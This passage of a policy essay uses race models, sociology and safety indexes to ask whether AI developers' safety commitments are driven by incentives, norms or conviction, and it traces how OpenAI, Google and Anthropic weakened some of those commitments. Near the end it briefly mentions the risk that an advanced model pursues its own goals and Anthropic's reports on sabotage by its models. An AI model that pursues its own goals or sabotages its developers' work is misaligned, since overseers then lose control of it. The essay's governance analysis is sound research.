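For example, with *v* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At *λ* = 0.9, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. The firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. Financial incentives alone could therefore lead an industry to hold back for years and then abandon restraint within weeks of one company's defection, even though this would look like a broken norm.

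Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the middle case, if rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, restraint survives only when the delay is short enough, because a long one lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues find, by contrast, that knowledge is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't punish each other afterwards. Real developers can watch and respond, so the newer model is probably the better guide. Even so, *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection sometimes backfires, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

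All these models treat the companies as identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, lists this assumption among its limitations. A simpler game can show what happens when one developer has stronger principles than the others, which models with identical companies can't.

### A game between two companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, asked when competing companies can cooperate on safety. Cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

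*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where it gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. More trust (a higher *p*) helps, as does anything that raises *a* or *b* or lowers *c* or *d*.

Suppose these are the payoffs to a company, and that its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops its safeguards |
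|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguards | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops its safeguards | 12 | 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two self-interested companies both drop their safeguards and end up with 7 when they could have had 10.

Now suppose that dropping safeguards costs a company *g*, so that the bottom row becomes 12 − *g* and 7 − *g*. If the rival keeps its safeguards, the company does better to keep its own when 10 > 12 − *g*, which means *g* > 2. If the rival drops them, it does better to keep its own when 4 > 7 − *g*, which means *g* > 3. So:

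- With *g* above 3, the company keeps its safeguards whatever its rival does.
- With *g* between 2 and 3, it keeps them only if its rival does.
- With *g* below 2, it drops them whatever its rival does.

If the company isn't sure what its rival will do, the condition from Askell and colleagues simplifies to *p* > 3 − *g*. At *g* = 2.2 a company must be more than 80% confident in its rival, but at *g* = 2.8 anything above 20% is enough. A modest increase in *g* can therefore make up for a lot of distrust. Some safety frameworks have a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals don't match them. A company with *g* between 2 and 3 would want such a clause.

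Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of failures, which amounts to a higher *g*. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

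Part of *g* may be danger to the company itself. Suppose that each company that drops its safeguards creates a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by 4. A company can avoid only the danger it creates itself, so the effect on its choice is the same as *g* = 4. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race game in which the danger falls more on the company that creates it. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but each unsafe round adds to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned, so a company may hold back just to protect itself.

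*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A change in such estimates can change a company's incentives even when no norm or law has changed. A company that comes to expect a loss of 4 rather than 1 from the danger has a reason to keep its safeguards. The estimate may also fall with each uneventful release, through the normalization of deviance.

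### Conscience or a fine

Three companies could each have *g* = 3.5 for different reasons. At the first, it comes entirely from the executives' consciences. At the second, it comes from a 50% chance of a fine of 7. At the third, conscience contributes 1.5 and an expected fine contributes 2. All three keep their safeguards whatever their rivals do, so we can't tell them apart by their conduct.

If the government abolishes the fine, the first company keeps its safeguards. The second drops them, and so does the third, because its *g* falls to only 1.5. If secrecy cuts the chance of getting caught from 50% to 10%, the fine of 7 costs the second company only 0.7 on average, so it drops its safeguards. The first keeps them because its conscience doesn't depend on being watched.

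Real repeals are harder to interpret because they lift the law from rivals too. Suppose a company's conscience is worth 2.5 and the expected fine is worth 1. After the repeal its *g* is 2.5, so it keeps its safeguards only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If it drops them because it expects the rival to do so, an observer might conclude that it had cared only about the fine, although a fine worth 1 could not have restrained it by itself. A more informative case would be a company that the law no longer covers but whose rivals are still bound by it.

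Guilt may depend on what the rival does. Someone who follows a norm might feel guilt that lowers her payoff by 4 if she drops safeguards that her rival keeps, and no guilt if the rival has already dropped them. When the payoff from dropping safeguards alone is 12, she behaves just like someone with a constant *g* of 2.5. Raising that payoff to 13 distinguishes them. The person with the constant *g* drops her safeguards because she gets 10.5 by doing so, while the norm follower would get only 9 and keeps hers.

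### Can only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

Conscience differs from a fine in that it may restrain only one company. If both companies face an expected fine of 4 for dropping their safeguards, both keep them and earn 10. If instead only one has a conscience worth 4, it keeps its safeguards and earns 4, while its rival drops them and earns 12. An investor choosing between the two would pick the rival.

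Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a similar argument in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024). It has four premises:

1. A frontier developer needs enormous sums of money and computing power, which it must get from investors and compute providers.
2. These backers won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.
3. They have enough leverage to get their way.
4. A developer that loses their support falls behind, and a profit-maximizer takes its place.

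Some models of competition predict that every frontier developer must maximize profit, whatever its founders believe, and will discard safety commitments that become inconvenient. The Financial Times opinion piece *AI companies are just companies* likewise argues that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, profit "will win every time".

The first premise is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic but weaker for Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from its other businesses. For Google, the argument therefore has to be about shareholders.

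The second premise is too strong. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it capped their returns, and into Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In support of Hermle and Leicht, these investors may have expected a reputation for safety to pay off, and OpenAI has since removed its cap. But investors can act only on what they notice, and a company whose leaders care about safety for its own sake can do more safety work than its investors realize.

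Executives' explanations don't establish whether norms or incentives drive safety practices. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was talking about rivals rather than investors, and someone who follows a norm could say the same.

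The best evidence for the third premise comes from OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and within days he was back in charge. Microsoft clearly had leverage as OpenAI's main backer and compute provider. But most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer would have put much less pressure on the board if they had wanted to stay. Staff with that much power could also use it to defend a safety practice.

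Premise four requires competition to drive out companies that give up profit. This takes time and works best when there are many close competitors, but there are only a few frontier developers. A company with a comfortable lead also has much more freedom to give up profit than one that is level with two rivals. Askell and colleagues cite research on long-running technology races in which a leader far ahead of its nearest rival has less incentive to trade safety for speed.

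Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that developers will drop safeguards that lose money overall, and some safeguards pay for themselves. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they say they don't find this plausible. They also warn that making this assumption can be self-fulfilling. In the two-company game, a company with *g* = 2.5 drops its safeguards once it is convinced that its rival cares only about profit. Hermle and Leicht give a good reason to expect expensive, unprofitable safeguards to erode over the years if rivals don't have them too. Their argument is much weaker for cheap safeguards and for predicting what a company with a secure lead will do this year.

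### Predictions

The table below applies the models to five events that could happen to a real developer, treating norms and convictions separately. Each prediction assumes that nothing else changes, so repealing a law, for example, leaves customers' demands as they were. "Committed staff" are people who support the practice for its own sake.

| Event | If incentives sustain the practice | If a norm sustains it | If conviction sustains it |
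|---|---|---|---|
| A rival drops the practice | The developer drops it too if keeping it alone now costs more than dropping it would | The developer keeps it until its leaders think too few others still comply, then drops it quickly | The developer keeps it |
| The practice becomes more expensive, but rivals keep it | The developer drops it as soon as it no longer pays | The developer keeps it through a moderate rise in cost | The developer keeps it, perhaps even through a large rise |
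| The government repeals a law that requires it | The developer drops it soon, unless customers, insurers or others still make it pay | The developer keeps it as long as its leaders expect rivals to do so | The developer keeps it |
| Nobody outside can check | The developer skimps, unless the practice protects the company itself | Leaders who think others comply keep it, but those who feared only disapproval stop | The developer keeps it |
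| Committed staff leave | Little changes, unless they are hard to replace or customers care | The practice weakens if their replacements don't share the norm | The practice weakens if the people who leave were the ones insisting on it |

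## Which companies adopted safety rules and which kept them

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangers), protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

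Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text of the commitments didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework. It required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if tests showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

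The ASL-3 rules for releasing a model were mainly about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet them, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it said it had hoped the original would make its staff develop safeguards faster by requiring them to treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model. It had also hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, in what it called a "race to the top", and that voluntary policies might then become industry standards or inform laws.

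A race to the top could work in two ways. Once one developer has a framework, journalists, officials and job applicants can ask the others why they have none, which gives those companies an incentive to write one. A framework can also change what rivals expect. In the two-company game above, a company with *g* = 2.5 keeps its safeguards only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If a rival's framework raises that confidence from 40% to 60%, the company will keep its safeguards even though its payoffs haven't changed. But a company that doubts its rival will follow the framework has no reason to become more confident.

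Anthropic thinks the policy made it build stronger safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade the rest of the industry and governments to act, but it didn't. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Any norm of the form "add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous" has this problem, because people can all accept the norm and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous yet.

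### How frameworks spread

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Then, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Four more have since made the same promise.

By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which weren't among the sixteen. The six original signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

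Some of the six, such as IBM, may have thought the promise hardly applied to them because they don't build frontier models. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which compete to build highly capable models. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, publishes about twice a year. Of the nine leading developers it covers, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had one.

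### Compulsion, imitation or a shared profession

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They described three routes:

- Compulsion: an organization conforms because a government, or another organization it depends on, demands it. The demand may be a law or just informal pressure.
- Imitation under uncertainty: managers who don't know what works copy an organization they consider successful.
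- Shared professional training: people with the same education and contacts bring the same ideas of good practice to whichever organization employs them.

Compulsion works through incentives, and professional training works largely through norms. Imitation is harder to classify. A manager who copies a rival because she can't tell which safeguards work would do so even if nobody expected her to, so she isn't following a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

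Professional ties explain Anthropic's adoption of the first safety framework in September 2023 better than compulsion does. METR introduced the idea, and its founder had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders, so the idea moved between people with similar backgrounds and worries. No law required a framework at the time, and METR had no power over Anthropic.

The timing of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety rules is consistent with both imitation and professional ties. Each company adopted its rules soon after a close rival did, when nobody knew which safeguards future models would need. But government interest in AI safety was also growing. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 29 governments called for better safety testing and more transparency from frontier developers. The companies may have been preparing for demands they expected anyway.

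Most of the later frameworks look more like a response to governments. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and the one in December 2025 covered twelve. In between, companies had to decide whether to keep the promises they made at Seoul. The pressure to do so was mild enough that six companies didn't publish a framework. Legal requirements have since increased that pressure, and the Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

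Official guidance also seems to have affected what the frameworks cover. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's framework now includes harmful manipulation, which matches a risk named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

The frameworks are most alike in the areas that require least of a company. All twelve describe some safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Only seven include an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities. A company that tests half-heartedly is less likely to discover that its model has crossed a threshold, so it may never apply the rest of its framework.

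Some companies adapted their safety rules to their own business. Cohere, which sells mainly to other businesses, focused on malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes. Nvidia also put more weight on risks in particular fields. If they were copying Anthropic, they copied the type of document more than its purpose.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that organizations can become more alike without getting better at what they do. xAI's framework may be an example. It contains thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that developers now feel they should have one, but much weaker evidence that they have accepted a norm of restraint.

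### Who kept the promises to the White House

The White House commitments allow a more detailed comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on the same 30 indicators. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments and didn't count leaks or news reports as evidence. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 items, and the whole team discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For example, it isn't obvious what a company has to do to "protect children".

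OpenAI scored 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

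The table shows the difference between members and non-members on each promise. The averages are calculated from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Promise | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-team models | 67% | 17% |
| Share information about risks | 83% | 35% |
| Protect model weights | 44% | 10% |
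| Research risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Report publicly on models | 81% | 54% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 88% |

(The 10% for model weights comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company. The paper's table gives it full marks, but its text gives it zero. With full marks, the average for all sixteen companies is 23%, and with zero it is the 17% in the paper's summary.)

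Company size doesn't explain the pattern. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, although it had signed only five months before the search for evidence ended in December 2024. Nvidia, also among the largest, scored 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than Amazon and Meta but scored higher.

Whether a promise is relevant to a company's business explains more. Wang and colleagues note that some promises made little sense for some signatories, such as extra security for model weights at companies that mostly don't develop models. A company that builds frontier models has far more reason to red-team them than one that adds AI features to office software. Consistent with this, the gap between members and non-members is 50 percentage points for red-teaming but only 23 for helping with society's greatest challenges, which any technology company can do.

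However, the widest gap, at 65 points, is for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The frontier developers did this, and others could have done it fairly easily, since many software companies already run such schemes, called bug bounties, and could extend them to AI. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as a way of preventing AI-powered cyber threats, but got no credit because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its own AI systems.

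### Silence scored as failure

A company may have received a zero just because it published too little. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

This matters most for the security of model weights. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft or unauthorized release of their weights. They attribute the improvement partly to their own project, which they say led some companies to disclose these measures for the first time. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable because the companies and criteria differ, but some of the low scores in the earlier study probably reflected missing disclosures rather than weak security.

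Nondisclosure is a less plausible explanation for some other low scores. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on the promise to run a bug bounty, which can't work in secret because outsiders need to know about it. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. A company can put both in the same document, so the difficulty of publishing can't explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues think market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Safety results attract fewer customers and may be used against the company in lawsuits.

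Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them received full credit because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

### Did belonging to a group make the difference?

The scores of Forum members look like evidence of a norm among peers. Staff at these companies meet, exchange information and help write technical guidance, so they have many chances to learn what the others do and expect. The four founding members also averaged higher scores than the two that joined later (78% against 67%).

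About 3 of the 34 points between members and non-members come from an indicator that gave credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Companies earned this credit mostly by being in the Forum, so this small part of the gap mostly reflects membership itself.

The early signers and the Forum members are also almost the same companies. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are members. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, much like the companies that signed later. Its score is at most weak evidence that the Forum mattered more than signing early, because Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

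The bigger difficulty is that the Forum is for companies that build frontier models, which had stronger reasons to red-team before they joined, and some were already doing so. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices may likewise have already been closer to what the White House asked for. To show that membership changed a company's behavior, we would want Amazon's and Meta's scores from before and after May 2024, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

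The Seoul promise produced a similar split. All six Forum members published a framework by December 2025, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. This is a useful second case because publishing a framework takes little effort and anyone can check whether a company has done it, so secrecy can't explain the difference. But it has the same weakness as the first case, since a framework for frontier models is more relevant to a company that builds them.

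Relevance probably explains much of the difference in both cases. A norm may well explain some of the rest, especially on bug bounties, but these studies can't separate its effect from the effect of whatever led the companies to join the Forum.

### What the newest indexes measure

Two indexes allow a more recent comparison. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index of safety practices, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and harm that products have already caused. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they know, deciding how much each indicator should count. The overall score is an average, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

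The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. A company could earn a point for disclosing a dangerous practice.

| Developer | Published safety framework | Safety index, 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Transparency index, 2025 (0 to 100) |
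|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | 31 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba | No | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | 18 |

The two rankings are broadly similar, but they aren't independent, because both rely mainly on public information. One of the safety index's six areas is information sharing, and the index gives credit for answering the institute's survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai did. xAI skipped it for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect missing information, though the reviewers also criticized xAI for serious gaps in its testing and for the sexualized images its chatbot had produced. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a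 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, but a developer could reject that policy and still take every precaution with its present models.

The safety index doesn't assess the security of model weights, because companies disclose too little about it. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create reputational pressure that will counteract the incentive to put profit first. If that works, companies will improve most on the practices the index can assess.

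Even so, the differences between American developers are hard to explain with the simplest version of the incentive hypothesis, which predicts that companies under the same pressures will behave alike. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have to follow the same federal laws and compete for many of the same researchers and users. Yet Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell.

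The transparency index shows even larger differences. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. In most of the larger subject areas, some companies disclosed nearly everything the researchers looked for and others disclosed nothing. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it rather than on industry-wide incentives.

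Incentives could still explain these differences, because companies in the same industry can have different incentives. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know what they are buying because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM may value openness for its own sake, or its customers may demand it, and its score of 95 fits either explanation. METR also counts IBM among the companies without a safety framework, so a company can be very open about its models without making any public rules about dangerous ones.

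Members of the Frontier Model Forum did much worse on transparency than on the White House promises. The five members in the index scored between 31 and 46, close to the average of 41. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. A norm could produce the same result if staff at each company thought it was fine to disclose about as much as the others did.

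OpenAI and Anthropic are especially similar, with the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. If they had chosen what to disclose independently and ended up with the same totals, we would expect only about 51 matches. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, plus 13 other items. Shared professional views could explain this, as could imitation or selling similar products to similar customers.

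The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how companies changed because the 2025 index was harder and kept only nine indicators unchanged. Seven companies also submitted reports on themselves, down from fourteen. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

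### Chinese developers

Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88 of the 100 transparency indicators, more than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so companies can evidently come to disclose very similar things without it. Both operate under the same government and release the weights of their leading models, which may be enough to explain the similarity.

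None of the three Chinese developers in the safety index has published a safety framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, which has published one. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. One reviewer described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks.

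If that is accurate, compulsion explains much of what these companies do about safety. But the evidence may be incomplete in a way that favors this explanation. Wan and colleagues warn that an index designed in the United States would miss other ways Chinese developers may submit to government oversight. Neither index gives a company points for rules it shows only to a regulator, and outsiders can't tell whether it wrote those rules willingly. DeepSeek is also subject to Chinese regulation but scored only about half as high as Alibaba on safety, so the law can't be the whole explanation even in China.

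## Safety commitments that were weakened or withdrawn

Following one company's promise over time removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies, since a company that rewrites a promise usually still has most of the same staff and customers. When a company weakens a promise, the norm behind it may have been too weak to outweigh the drawbacks of keeping it, or the incentives to keep it may have changed. The company's leaders may also have changed their view of what responsibility requires. Leaders usually give this last explanation, and it is most believable when the new view costs the company money.

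### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created an alignment team to work on ensuring that AI much more intelligent than people does what its developers intend. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

OpenAI never published a weaker version of the promise. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

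OpenAI's promise was hard to check. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so if that total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread this computing power over the four years, so in 2024 it could still have claimed that most of it would come later.

After the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI needed chips to serve paying customers. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which probably hurt his team. But the team was short of computing power before its leaders left, so their departure doesn't fully explain the shortage. OpenAI didn't argue that alignment needed less computing power than it had thought. The team's norm probably had little influence on the people who allocated chips once the chips had a more profitable use.

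### Military customers

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then published shorter rules that still forbade customers to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. It said it wanted clearer, more general rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

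In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on February 4, 2025. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

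Two weeks before Google's change, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the leading American ones, and President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all opened their models to American defense work in 2024. Google's staff had also lost influence. In 2018 their protest led Google to let the Maven contract lapse, but in 2024 Google kept a cloud contract with Israel and fired dozens of employees who protested against it.

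Google's norm against military work could have collapsed because rivals stopped following it. Changed incentives explain the reversal at least as well, because defense work had become more attractive and protest less of a threat. Hassabis and Manyika may sincerely hold the view they expressed, which many people share. But the new view opened up a large market for both companies, and it would be more convincing if either company had turned down business to honor it.

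### OpenAI's competitor clause

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's April revision of its safety framework, requires adequate safeguards before release for any model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The update lets OpenAI relax its requirements, on four conditions, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before the update, OpenAI's requirements hadn't depended on what rivals did.

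- It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The requirement of public acknowledgment is the easiest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI would be breaking its rules if it relaxed a safeguard in secret. The condition about overall risk is much looser. Suppose a rival's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 4%, and an unguarded OpenAI model would raise it further, but only to 4.5%, because most attackers would already be using the rival's. OpenAI could call the extra half a percentage point small, although it equals half the original risk. Several other companies could then make the same argument.

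The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival sets a minimum for its safeguards, but that minimum may be low. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Every company with the same clause could do the same. The least careful developer would then set the standard for the others, though they would stay slightly above it. OpenAI's leadership, advised by a group of its own safety staff, decides whether to make the adjustment.

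The clause resembles the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition of a norm, but a self-interested company with *g* between 2 and 3 in the two-company game would also want such a clause. The promise to stay ahead of the rival is slightly better evidence of a norm, since the self-interested company would drop its safeguards altogether. But the promise requires no sacrifice until a rival misbehaves, so it is still weak evidence.

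In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. The framework now prioritizes dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The move could well reflect a changed view of which dangers a safety framework should cover, but it also means that OpenAI won't have to hold back a model under the framework for being too persuasive.

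### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under an earlier version of the policy, the company could release or even store a model only if the model was still well short of the next capability threshold or the stricter safeguards were already in place. Its pause commitment required it to stop if a model reached the threshold before those safeguards were ready.

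Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 without that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises unilaterally to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and have security good enough to protect model weights against most governments' hackers. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

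Anthropic added two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why the company is going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public.

Version 3.0 also raised the threshold for AI that can do AI research. The old threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company dropped its promise to make that case.

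The timing of the change looks bad for Anthropic because the company removed a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. However, the company had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day, so it was doing much of the work that the old threshold would have required.

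### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some critics say it did, because a promise to stop is worth something only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. The main defense is that the promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, and conclude that all of its commitments were conditional in principle.

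That defense works better for the 2025 policy than for the original. As Williams and Freund explain in a footnote, the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards wouldn't have been enough. The second version, in October 2024, also allowed an exception if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

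So the promise lost much of its force sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. The company's summary of notable changes in October 2024 omits the broader exception and describes the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. The critics have a strong case on this point, since someone who joined or praised the company because of the 2023 promise had little reason to know that it had changed.

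Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's February 2026 update weakened promises about future safeguards but didn't lower any existing ones. They at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, because it made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, but became more positive after studying the details. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they are right, withdrawing the commitment didn't change any practice, and critics who valued it for its effect on behavior lost less than it seems.

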